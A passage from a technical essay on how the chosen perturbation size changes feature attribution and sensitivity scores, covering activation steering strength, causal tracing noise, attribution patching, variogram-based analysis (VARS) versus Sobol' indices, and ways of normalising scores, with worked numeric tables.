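|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Adapted to each input | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best for each input | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

The adaptive method was only slightly better than a well-tuned fixed strength, especially on Wikipedia. But the last row shows that the best strength differs between inputs. With the tuned strength, 11.2% of the Wikipedia tokens were in the wrong language, and changing only the strength would have corrected more than half of them.

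*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains why even the sign of an effect can depend on α. In its simplified model, steering multiplies each token's weight by e^(αM), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. M measures how much more likely the token is in text with the target concept than in text without it. Suppose there are only three tokens, with M equal to 0, 1 and 2.

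| α | Probability, M = 0 | Probability, M = 1 | Probability, M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.978 |

The middle token gains 0.225 in probability at α = 2 but loses 0.068 at α = 6, because it first draws probability from the token with M = 0 and later loses it to the token with M = 2. An analyst using α = 2 would therefore report that the direction promotes the token, while one using α = 6 would report that it suppresses the token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues observed this rise and fall in real language models, and tested their predictions on eleven of them. The probability that a response showed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve instead.

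At very large strengths, the output stops depending on the prompt. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard length before it predicts a token, so if αv is much longer than the original activation, that activation contributes almost nothing to the rescaled vector. An effect measured at this strength therefore reflects the steering vector rather than how the model processed the text.

Very small strengths are uninformative if the analyst measures the model's average prediction error (loss). Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the loss of their simplified model grows in proportion to α² near α = 0, and found the same U shape in real models. Dividing the increase in loss by α gives a score proportional to α, as with the squared error of the linear model earlier, so the score approaches zero as the strength does.

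The same α can also have different effects in different layers, because activations vary in length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that a fixed strength can be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. It therefore expresses α as a fraction of the activation's length, from 0 to 1. An α of 0.1 adds a vector of length 7.5 to an activation of length 75, and one of length 18.8 to an activation of length 188.

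*Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that layers respond alike when perturbed by the same fraction of their activation's length. It reports these two lengths for layers 22 and 24 of a model with 2 billion parameters, and its steering coefficients also scale with the activation's length. The same coefficients therefore produced a perturbation about 2.5 times as large in layer 24, where the model's text became incoherent. In a late layer of a larger model, most of the features tested needed coefficients above the highest one tried.

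The size of a perturbation also depends on how many places the analyst perturbs, much like the area of a patch in an image. Researchers usually make a model refuse requests by adding a weak vector at every token. Finlayson and colleagues instead added a stronger one at a single token, and the model still refused a harmless request. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), increasing the scaling factor worked like an on/off switch, while increasing the number of steered layers had a gradual effect. That paper's method rescales parts of the network instead of adding a vector, and its measurement was the shift in internal activations, so the result doesn't contradict the smoother curves that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found.

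### Causal tracing and its noise

Causal tracing is an older method for finding which activations carry a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran GPT-2 XL three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle":

- In the clean run, they saved all the activations.
- In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle".
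- In the restored run, they kept the noise but put one clean activation back.

An activation's score is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts, the highest average score at the subject's last token was 8.7 percentage points, in layer 15.

The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. If r is the typical distance between an embedding and the average embedding, the noise moved an embedding by about 3r. The embeddings of two unrelated tokens are typically about 1.4r apart, so the noise moved an embedding roughly twice as far as replacing the token with an unrelated one would have.

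This size limits how high the scores can be. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, so an activation that completely restored the clean prediction would score about 18.5 points. When Meng and colleagues used noise of only one standard deviation, the probability fell so little that they could hardly tell which activations mattered. If weaker noise lowers the probability by 1 point, even an activation that completely restores the clean prediction scores only about 1 point.

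Meng and colleagues also tried uniform noise between −3 and 3 standard deviations, which gave smaller effects. Its standard deviation is only about 1.7 times that of the embeddings. Noise that matched the mean and spread of real embeddings in every direction was also strong enough to use, although its overall variance was no larger than that of the noise that was too weak. The direction of the noise therefore matters as well as its size. Meng and colleagues describe their results as robust to these changes, but this is true only of where the high scores appeared, not of how high they were.

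The noise level also has to suit the model. They used 0.025 for GPT-J and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX to match the size of those models' embeddings. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports causal tracing noise of 0.094, which would be nearly four times too large for GPT-J by that rule.

### Noise compared with swapped tokens

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another run. Instead of adding noise, an analyst can corrupt the prompt by replacing tokens, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two approaches in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

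They first tested 145 pairs of factual prompts on GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the scores peaked clearly around layer 16, much as Meng and colleagues had found, but the peak was barely noticeable with swapped tokens. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped tokens. Meng and colleagues' results had seemed more robust because they compared different kinds of noise but hadn't tried swapping in real tokens.

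Zhang and Nanda then looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the main classes of heads for this task. They counted a head as detected if its score was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they scored heads by the probability of the right name, swapping and noise each detected six of the 13 heads in those classes, but not the same six. Swapping detected one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output, while noise detected none.

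The results may differ partly because noise produces off-distribution inputs. On clean prompts, the name-copying heads put 58% of their attention on the right name on average. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring a group of earlier heads that direct this attention brought the output fully back to normal after a swap, but only about halfway after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that the results with noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did.

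Noise and swaps differ in direction as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. In the sentences about names, the probability of the right name was 13% after adding noise and 3% after a swap. Noise obscures who gave the book, whereas replacing "John" with "Mary" changes the giver to Mary. A perturbation that moves the embedding further can therefore change the output less. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible, because the model then processes ordinary text.

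The number of layers the analyst restores together also affects the scores. Restoring 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers at once gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the scores from restoring the same layers one by one. A group's score therefore can't simply be divided among its layers.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that testing every neuron in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt would take 2.7 billion runs. Attribution patching, or AtP, estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation.

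Let a be a component's activation in the clean run, a′ its activation in the run on the other prompt, and Δ = a′ − a. Let L(a) be the measure of the output, such as the log probability of the right answer, and define g(t) = L(a + tΔ). At t = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at t = 1 the swap is complete. Then:

effect of the full swap = g(1) − g(0)

AtP estimate = Δ · ∇L(a) = g′(0)

AtP measures the slope g′(0) over an infinitely small step at the start of the swap and assumes that this slope stays the same all the way to a′. By Taylor's theorem, the full effect is g′(0) + g″(s)/2 for some s between 0 and 1, so the error is g″(s)/2. Since g″ contains two factors of Δ, doubling Δ doubles the estimate but roughly quadruples the error, if the curvature stays similar.

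The error can be extreme when the swap starts in a flat region. In the earlier example, the slope along direction A is about 0.00009 at the start, so AtP would estimate that a swap of 10 units changes the probability by 0.0009. The actual change is almost exactly 1.

Kramár and colleagues found this problem in attention. When only one token's score varies, the attention to that token follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is flat at both ends. Suppose a swap lowers z from 8 to 0. The attention falls from 0.9997 to 0.5, but the slope at z = 8 is only 0.0003, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.003. Their correction recalculates the attention exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model.

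The second problem is that a component's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. If AtP overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gets −0.99, and the estimated total drops to 0.01. GradDrop corrects for this by repeating the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averaging the absolute values. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate is 1, so the component no longer looks irrelevant.

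The version with both corrections is called AtP*. In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, plain AtP found the most important components with less compute than the other shortcuts, and the corrections found many that it had missed. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many pairs of prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one pair.

AtP's success need not conflict with the flat regions described above, because the experiments perturbed different things. Kramár and colleagues changed single neurons and parts of attention heads, for which the model's response is closer to linear. The studies of flat regions changed the whole residual stream at a token. For whole layers, Kramár and colleagues are less sure that AtP is accurate and suggest that analysts may want to run the full swap.

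They also tested only whether AtP ranks components correctly, not whether its estimates have the right size. They use it to choose candidates and then measure each one with a full swap. If one component has an AtP estimate of 0.2 and another has a full-swap effect of 0.3, the second doesn't necessarily matter more, because the AtP estimate relies on a constant slope and the full-swap measurement doesn't.

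## What can be reported instead of one score at one size?

The simplest alternative to a single score is a size sweep, in which the analyst computes every feature's score at several perturbation sizes and reports them all. For the earlier model f = 2x₁ + 5x₂² at the input (1, 0), sizes of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 give x₁ a rate score of 2 each time, while the score of x₂ rises from 0.05 to 5. The two lines cross between 0.3 and 1 on a plot, and the analyst can find that the ranking reverses at 0.4 with a few extra runs in that interval.

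A published sweep of perturbation sizes lets readers compare two studies' scores at any size both studies cover. If another analyst reports a score of 2.5 for x₂ at δ = 0.5, a reader can look up δ = 0.5 on the published curve and find the same score.

### Recomputing scores over a grid of sizes

A sensible grid of perturbation sizes multiplies the size by a constant factor at each step, because evenly spaced sizes would leave out most of the small ones. Testing 20 features at eight sizes in both directions takes 321 model runs per input, including one for the unperturbed input. Testing them at one size in one direction takes 21.

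Twenty features form 190 pairs, and many of the pairs that change order as the perturbation size changes will involve features that hardly matter. Recording the top few features at each size, and noting where that list changes, is more useful than reporting every reversal. If the features have different units, the analyst has to put the sizes on a common scale, such as standard deviations, and the size at which two features swap places depends on that scale.

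A grid of perturbation sizes can miss a reversal in ranking. In the earlier example, where features A and B have jumps at distances of 0.2 and 0.5, both score zero at size 0.1 and B scores higher at size 1. A grid of only those two sizes misses the range between 0.2 and 0.5, where A ranks first. For a decision tree, an analyst who can inspect the splits can avoid this by including one size just beyond the distance to each split, since the raw change is constant between splits.

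An individual conditional expectation curve gives the same information in another form. It plots the model's prediction for one input as a single feature varies and the others stay fixed. As *fmeffects* points out, the raw change for any step is the difference between two points on this curve, and the rate score is the slope of the line joining them. But the curve usually covers the feature's whole range, so parts of it probably show the model extrapolating. The package's documentation also allows analysts to explore several step sizes, but recommends reasoning beforehand about which to use. This makes it harder to pick the size with the most striking result afterwards.

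### The variogram

A sweep at one input doesn't describe the whole model. Razavi and Gupta (2015), who work on models of Earth and environmental systems, extended the idea to the full input space in *Variogram Analysis of Response surfaces (VARS)*. They had argued that existing methods can give conflicting results because they measure different properties of the model. VARS uses the variogram, a measure from spatial statistics of how much a quantity differs between two places a given distance apart.

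For feature i, the variogram is half the mean squared change in output between points that differ by h in that feature and agree in all the others:

γ(h) = ½ × average of (f(x₁, …, xᵢ + h, …, x_d) − f(x))²

Here h is the perturbation size, and the average covers the whole input space. The square root of 2γ(h) is the root mean square of the raw change, in output units. Dividing that by h gives a typical rate score.

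Suppose the model is x₁ + 0.1·sin(10πx₂), and both features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Raising x₁ by h always raises the output by h, so the variogram for x₁ is h²/2. The feature x₂ adds a small wave that repeats every 0.2 units. Its variogram is 0.005(1 − cos 10πh), apart from an effect of a few percent at the edges of the range.

At very short distances, x₂ has the higher variogram because the sides of the wave are steep. But the wave never changes the output by more than 0.2, while the effect of x₁ keeps growing with distance. The two variograms cross at h ≈ 0.13, and x₁ has the higher one at larger distances. At h = 0.2, a full period of the wave, the variogram of x₂ is zero.

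### Derivatives and Sobol' indices as limiting cases

Razavi and Gupta proved that two older families of global measures are limiting cases of VARS. One is the derivative-based family, which includes the Morris method. As h shrinks, the output change approaches h times the slope, so γ(h)/h² approaches half the mean squared slope.

The other family consists of Sobol' indices, which divide the variance of the output among the features. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, use the two most common ones. For independent features, these are:

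first-order index = variance of (average output at each value of feature i) / total variance

total index = average of (variance of the output when only feature i varies) / total variance

The first-order index is the share of the output variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the value of feature i. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if they learned every feature except i. A gap between the two indicates interactions. For the product x₁·x₂, with both features independent and centred on zero, each feature has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1, because its effect depends entirely on the other feature and averages to zero.

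Jansen's estimator links the total Sobol' index to the variogram. It replaces feature i with a new random value instead of moving it by a fixed h. Half the mean squared change in output is then the average variance due to that feature, and dividing it by the total variance gives the total index. This averages γ over all the distances that can separate two random values. For a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean distance is a third of the range, so Sobol' indices mostly describe large perturbations.

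The table shows the measures for the wave example.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared slope | 1 | 4.93 | x₂ |
| γ(0.05) | 0.00125 | 0.005 | x₂ |
| γ(0.1) | 0.005 | 0.01 | x₂ |
| γ(0.2) | 0.02 | 0 | x₁ |
| γ(0.5) | 0.125 | 0.01 | x₁ |
| Total Sobol' index | 0.94 | 0.06 | x₁ |

An analyst using derivatives would report that x₂ matters most, while one using Sobol' indices would report that x₁ accounts for 94% of the variance. The variogram shows that both are right and that the ranking switches when the perturbation size reaches about 13% of the range.

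In *Insights into sensitivity analysis of Earth and environmental systems models*, Haghnegahdar and Razavi looked for this kind of dependence in real applications by applying VARS to environmental models, including the hydrological programs MESH, SWAT and HydroGeoSphere. They found that the analyst's subjective choice of scale had significant consequences, and that modellers commonly overlook it. In *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, a position paper by 26 researchers, Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues agree that perturbation size can profoundly affect derivative-based methods.

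The ranking doesn't always change, though. Newman and colleagues compared seven methods on simulators of river flow, water quality and barley growth, with 10,000 runs for nearly every method. The rankings agreed well on each simulator's main output, with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings, between 0.80 and 0.89. The scores differed more. After they scaled each method's scores to add up to 1, the leading parameter in the water-quality model had a share of 0.27 by the combined Morris score described earlier and 0.54 by the total Sobol' index. In the crop model, the shares were 0.28 and 0.63. Part of this gap arises because Sobol' indices are based on squared changes, which increases the largest shares, so perturbation size isn't the only possible cause.

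Their comparison also included VARS-TO, a way of estimating the total Sobol' index from a variogram. It sums γ(h) and the covariance between outputs at inputs h apart. As h grows, γ(h) usually rises and the covariance falls, but under the method's assumptions their sum stays the same. Newman and colleagues used h = 0.1 and got almost the same results as with Sobol' indices. The theory predicts this agreement, so it doesn't show that the simulators respond the same way to small and large perturbations.

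### Integrating over sizes

A curve for every feature is a lot to report, so Razavi and Gupta also summarise each variogram in a few numbers. These are called IVARS, for integrated variogram, and each is the area under γ(h) from zero up to a chosen distance H:

IVARS = ∫₀ᴴ γ(h) dh

Analysts commonly set H at 10%, 30% and 50% of the feature's range, which gives IVARS10, IVARS30 and IVARS50. In the wave example, the area for x₁ is H³/6. At these three distances, the area for x₂ is 0.005·H, because the cosine term integrates to zero.

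| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVARS10 | 0.00017 | 0.0005 | x₂ |
| IVARS30 | 0.0045 | 0.0015 | x₁ |
| IVARS50 | 0.0208 | 0.0025 | x₁ |

The result of this integration still depends on scale, although *Vectorized Uncertainty Propagation and Input Probability Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) describes it as removing that dependence. The analyst chooses H instead of h, and in the table the ranking reverses when H passes about 0.18.

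An integral also gives the larger distances more influence, because γ usually grows with h. For x₁, seven eighths of IVARS50 comes from distances above 0.25. In this example, an analyst who reports only IVARS50 would therefore get nearly the same ranking as from Sobol' indices and would miss the fine wave. Reporting all three numbers is more informative, because a feature that ranks first by IVARS10 and last by IVARS50 probably acts through small-scale fluctuations.

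### The dispute over VARS

Arnald Puy, Samuele Lo Piano and Andrea Saltelli criticised VARS in *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020), mainly because it doesn't clearly define an important feature. Sobol' indices define importance as the share of the output's variance that a feature is responsible for. VARS gives a curve and several areas, which can rank features differently. If x₂ ranks first by IVARS10 and x₁ by IVARS50, VARS doesn't determine which is more important.

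The position paper that Razavi and Gupta signed with all three critics gives the best available reply. It recommends that analysts decide which question the analysis should answer, then choose a method to suit it. On this view, they don't need a single definition of importance. An engineer who wants to know which measurement would most reduce the uncertainty of a forecast needs a Sobol' index. Someone who wants to know how the forecast responds to a 5% change in soil moisture needs γ at that distance.

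Sobol' indices also depend on a size, the range over which each feature varies. If x₁ in the wave example varies between 0 and 0.1 instead of 0 and 1, its share of the variance falls from 94% to 14%, and x₂ ranks first. Newman and colleagues found the choice of ranges particularly critical. Some combinations of settings in their crop model produced impossible amounts of leaf, so they narrowed the ranges and ran the analysis again. They also describe Paleari and Confalonieri's proposal for a "sensitivity analysis of the sensitivity analysis", which is in effect a size sweep for Sobol' indices because it repeats the calculation with many plausible sets of ranges.

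The objection therefore applies to IVARS when an analyst presents it as a general measure of importance. It is much weaker against the variogram itself, because γ(h) has a clear meaning at every h.

The second disagreement is about efficiency. Razavi and Gupta reported that their version of the method was at least 10 to 100 times as efficient as the Morris and Sobol' approaches. Their version uses star-shaped samples, in which the analyst picks a random centre and places evenly spaced points along each feature's axis through it. Ten points on an axis form 45 pairs, with nine pairs one step apart, eight two steps apart and so on, so ten runs provide information about nine distances. But because the pairs share points, they carry less information than 45 independent pairs would.

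Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli compared VARS-TO with Jansen's estimator and concluded that VARS-TO did not have the advantage claimed for it. They see VARS as a complement to Sobol' indices rather than a replacement. They tested only the total index, however, and an analyst may want the whole variogram. The pairs of runs used in Jansen's estimator are many different distances apart, so an analyst who has computed Sobol' indices this way can sort the pairs by distance and get a rough variogram without running the model again.

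Razavi's group now applies VARS to machine learning. The University of Saskatchewan's *Variogram Analysis of Response Surfaces (VARS)* describes a version called X-VARS, which covers a model's entire response surface instead of its behaviour near the available data. Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026), in *Ilya M. Sobol’ (1926–2025)*, report that X-VARS is substantially more efficient than SHAP and gives more insight into how effects depend on scale. The drawback for models trained on data is that predictions for off-distribution inputs count towards γ as much as any others.

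### A measure of straightness beside each score

If an analyst wants to keep a single step, they can add a number that shows how well the resulting score describes the rest of the step. The straightness measure from Scholbeck and colleagues, which they call the non-linearity measure, does this for the raw change. Let u be the fraction of the step completed, f(u) the model's output at that point, g(u) the straight line between the two ends and m the model's average output along the step. Then:

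measure = 1 − ∫₀¹ (f(u) − g(u))² du / ∫₀¹ (f(u) − m)² du

For x² and a step from 0 to h, the output is h²u², the line is h²u and the average is h²/3. The factor h⁴ cancels from the two integrals, leaving 1/5 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/30 in the numerator and 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45 in the denominator. Their ratio is 0.375, and subtracting it from 1 gives the earlier value of 0.625 for every h.

A value of 0 means the straight line fits no better than a constant at the model's average output, and the measure has no lower limit. For x² and a step from −1 to 1, the line is flat at a height of 1, while the curve dips to 0 in the middle. The integral in the numerator is six times the one in the denominator, so the measure is −5. The raw change for this step is zero, and a reader who saw only that change might conclude that the feature has no effect.

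This measure, taken at one step size, gives information only about smaller sizes. If it equals exactly 1 for a step of 2, the model is linear along the whole step, so the rate score is the same at every smaller size. If it is even slightly below 1, the rate score can still be very different at very small sizes. For the earlier function 2x + 0.01·sin(1000x) and a step from 0 to 1, the measure is above 0.999, but the slope at zero is 12 and the rate score for the whole step is 2.01.

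When a step changes several features at once, the measure follows only one path from start to end. According to *fmeffects*, it only considers changes where all the features move in the same proportion. For example, if the step adds 10 square metres and one room, the halfway point adds 5 square metres and half a room. The model's predictions may curve more along other paths to the same endpoint.

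The calculation needs the model's output at several points along the step. An analyst could also publish these outputs, which would give readers a small sweep of perturbation sizes without any extra model runs.

### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

The measure above reduces the response along the step to one number. *DECAF* (You, 2026) instead sorts the response into three parts by how each relates to the final result. The method takes two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a photograph of a dog on grass and the same dog on a beach. Both versions begin as the same uninformative image, for instance a blurred one, and gradually turn into the full photographs. At each stage, the analyst records the difference between the model's outputs for the two versions.

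If the final difference reaches a chosen threshold, every earlier difference with the same sign counts as evidence and every one with the opposite sign counts as contradiction. If the final difference is below the threshold, the whole response counts as fragility. The three parts, averaged over the stages, add up to the average absolute difference. With nine stages, the method takes 18 model runs per image.

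You audited 72 image classifiers with ImageNet-9, a collection of photographs with nine classes of object and interchangeable backgrounds. Of these classifiers, 24 were existing models and 48 were trained for the study on different versions of the data. You identified three behaviours to compare with the three parts:

- For evidence, a new background changed the prediction substantially.
- For contradiction, the model switched to the class that usually goes with the new background.
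- For fragility, the new background had almost no final effect, but other changes to the background altered the prediction.

You then compared cases with different behaviours whose average absolute differences were within 5% of each other. In 96.4% of 8,289 such comparisons, the largest of the three parts matched a behaviour that was present. Using magnitude alone was right 35.0% of the time, close to guessing among three options.

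Some of that agreement is built into the definitions. The fragile behaviour only counts for pairs with a final difference below 0.02, and if the method uses the same threshold, it labels every such pair as fragile. A separate test on these pairs is also hard to interpret. You reports that fragility identified the sensitive pairs far better than total magnitude, with scores of 0.878 and 0.433, where 0.5 is chance. But when the final difference is below the threshold, the formulas make fragility and total magnitude equal, so their scores should be the same. The two scores may come from different thresholds or sets of pairs.

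The experiment on changing the path gives better support for using the three parts in comparisons. It kept the two final photographs fixed and revealed them either by gradually removing the blur from the whole image or region by region. The region-by-region path raised total response by nearly 80% and more than quadrupled fragility, but evidence hardly changed. Across the 72 models, the rank correlation between the two paths for total response was only 0.17 for one type of background change and 0.26 for another. For evidence, it was 0.86 and 0.77. Analysts who use different paths but the same endpoints can therefore compare evidence more safely than total response.

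Changing the endpoint is different. The table shows the three parts for the earlier function 3x − x² with steps of 2, 3 and 4 from x = 0, where each path runs from the original value to the perturbed one.

| δ | Final change | Evidence | Contradiction | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.46 | 1.13 | 0 |

In all three rows, a small increase in x raises the output. The method counts this rise as evidence in the first row, fragility in the second and contradiction in the third, because the final change differs. It thus describes what happens on the way to a perturbation that the analyst still has to choose.

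The evidence scores can also rank parts of images. In a test that changed the parts in a different way from the method, the rank correlation with the measured effects rose from 0.324 when scoring only the final change to 0.406 with nine stages. In a test that used the same deletion as the method, it rose only from 0.371 to 0.379. Intermediate stages therefore seem to help most when the scores are applied to a different perturbation.

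### Fixing the change in output

An analyst can also fix the change in output, t, instead of the perturbation size, δ, and find the smallest perturbation of each feature that produces that change. Features that need a smaller perturbation rank higher. As *fmeffects* notes, counterfactual explanations work this way, since they look for the smallest change that leads to a target prediction. Yang and colleagues used the same approach for their network agent.

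For f = 2x₁ + 5x₂² at the input (1, 0), raising the output by t requires increasing x₁ by t/2 or changing x₂ by √(t/5).

| t | Perturbation needed, x₁ | Perturbation needed, x₂ | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | x₁ |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | tie |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 | x₂ |

The ranking reverses at t = 0.8. This is the same reversal as before, because at δ = 0.4 both features change the output by 0.8. The analyst now has to choose t instead of δ, and rankings from studies that used different values of t aren't comparable.

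The reversed procedure solves the problem of zero scores. In the earlier Blackjack example, the agent with a total of 14 and an agent that ignores its total both scored zero with a step of one point. The smallest perturbation that changes the first agent's action is three points, while no perturbation changes the second's.

If the output only rises with the feature, the analyst can find the smallest step that raises the output by t by repeatedly halving an interval, and seven runs narrow the interval to less than 1% of its original width. If the output rises and falls, halving can miss the nearest crossing, so the analyst has to scan outwards from the observed value. A very small t also makes the result depend on tiny fluctuations in the output. For 2x + 0.01·sin(1000x) at zero, raising the output by 0.01 takes a step of about 0.001, but it would take 0.005 without the sine term. At t = 1,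 the sine term hardly affects the result.

### When a decision boundary supplies the target

Sometimes a decision boundary determines t, so the choice isn't arbitrary. If a bank approves loans when a model's score reaches 3, an applicant with a score of 2 needs an increase of 1, and is likely to ask how to get it. The same applies to the braking car, where the only possible change in output is a switch to the nearest other action.

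However, the perturbation size t needed to reach a boundary differs between inputs. Suppose the bank's model is f = 2x₁ + 5x₂². The first applicant, at (1, 0), needs an increase of 0.5 in x₁ or a change of 0.45 in x₂, so x₂ ranks first. The second applicant, at (1.3, 0), has a score of 2.6 and needs 0.2 in x₁ or 0.28 in x₂, so x₁ ranks first. Both rankings are correct, but the model applies the same rule to both applicants, and the rankings differ only because the second applicant is closer to the boundary.

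The boundary may also move without a change to the model. If the bank lowers the required score to 2.5, the second applicant already qualifies, while the first needs 0.25 in x₁ or 0.32 in x₂, so x₁ now ranks first for that applicant. An analyst comparing results from before and after the change would see the ranking reverse because of the bank's policy. Publishing the threshold next to the distances lets readers recognise the cause.

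A classifier with more than two classes has several decision boundaries. A small change to a photograph labeled "wolf" might switch the label to "dog", while switching it to "boat" might take a large change. The analyst has to state whether the target is a particular class or any other class, because different features may matter for different targets.

Other models have no natural boundary. A forecast of house prices doesn't switch decisions at any particular price, although a buyer's $300,000 limit could serve as a boundary. The choice of t then needs the same kind of justification as the choice of δ. Even where a boundary exists, the nearest crossing may lie outside the data. If an applicant would need a 300% increase in income to get a loan, and no one in the training data had such an income, the 300% figure depends on how the model extrapolates, so it is safer to report that no crossing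 exists within the observed range.

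## What does normalisation make comparable?

Analysts often divide finished scores by a common quantity, such as the highest score or the sum of all scores. This makes two score vectors comparable if they differ only by a constant factor. But changing the perturbation size usually multiplies each feature's score by a different factor. For example, the earlier model 2x₁ + 5x₂² has scores of (2, 0.5) at δ = 0.1 and (2, 5) at δ = 1.

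### Scaling two score vectors

The table applies five common methods to this example. The first row starts from the raw changes, (0.2, 0.05) and (2, 5), and the others start from the rate scores. The fourth row uses an assumed standard deviation of 4 for the model's output across the dataset.

| Method | δ = 0.1 | δ = 1 | What it equalises | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by δ | (2, 0.5) | (2, 5) | a linear model's scores at all sizes | the total change in output |
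| Divide by the highest score | (1, 0.25) | (0.4, 1) | the top score | the overall level |
| Divide by the sum | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.29, 0.71) | the total | the overall level |
| Divide by the output's standard deviation | (0.5, 0.125) | (0.5, 1.25) | the units of the output | the change in those units |
| Replace scores with ranks | (1st, 2nd) | (2nd, 1st) | the set of values | the gaps between scores |

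After normalisation, the scales match, but x₁ still ranks first at one perturbation size and x₂ at the other. Dividing by the highest score or the sum also adds a disagreement. The score of x₁ was 2 at both sizes, but its share of the sum falls from 0.8 to 0.29 because the score of x₂ rose. Shares also depend on which features the analyst includes. Adding a third feature with a score of 2.5 to the vector (2, 0.5) halves the share of x₁ to 0.4, although the model's response to x₁ has not changed.

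The output's standard deviation doesn't depend on δ, so dividing the two scores of x₁ by it keeps them equal. Methods based on squared changes, such as Sobol' indices, divide by the variance instead.

Ranks discard the most information. For example, the score vectors (2, 1.99) and (2, 0.01) have the same ranks. But ranks can stay the same when a change in perturbation size alters the shares. Between δ = 0.5 and δ = 1, the scores change from (2, 2.5) to (2, 5), so x₂ stays first while its share rises from 0.56 to 0.71.

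### Dividing by the highest score in a run

For analysts who want scores from different perturbation sizes to be closer to the same level, Wang and colleagues suggest dividing every score by the highest one across all features and time steps. Unlike scaling each time step separately, this preserves the ratios between scores at different time steps.

For the braking car, this makes the peaks equally high but leaves their widths different. The table adds the scaled scores to the earlier example.

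| δ | Non-zero steps | Score | Sum before scaling | Scaled score | Sum after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 40 | 200 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 10 | 200 | 1 | 20 |

If the car moves a distance v per step and the action changes by J, the score is J/δ for δ/v steps. The scores therefore sum to J/v, which doesn't depend on δ. After scaling, the peak is 1 and the sum is δ/v, so scaling makes the peaks equal but the sums unequal. In a real run the car's speed varies, so the sum before scaling is only roughly constant.

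With a δ one tenth as large, the published peak would be ten times as high but last for about two time steps instead of 20. Scaling would set both peaks to 1, but the car's position would still appear to matter for ten times as long in one plot as in the other. An analyst interested in the total influence during the approach should therefore leave the rate scores unscaled.

The scaling can also distort scores that didn't depend on δ. Suppose the agent responds linearly to another feature, with a rate score of 2 at every size. Dividing by peaks of 40, 20 and 10 turns this into 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, so the feature seems to become four times as important.

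### Comparing different models

Dividing each model's scores by its highest score can make a nearly insensitive model look like a sensitive one. Suppose perturbing income and age changes one credit model's predicted probability by 0.4 and 0.1, and another's by 0.004 and 0.001. Both models then have the scaled scores (1, 0.25), even though the first responds a hundred times as strongly.

Removing the overall level of the scores is correct when that level is meaningless. If one model predicts prices in dollars and another in hundreds of dollars, a hundredfold difference between their scores may come entirely from the units. Publishing the divisor next to the scaled scores lets readers recover the original values.

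*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of saliency maps for different kinds of image classifier, removes the level because it compares only where the important pixels are. It takes absolute values, which discards the sign of each score, then scales each map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The lowest-scoring pixel gets 0 even if it matters. For example, scores of 10, 9.5 and 9 become 1, 0.5 and 0.

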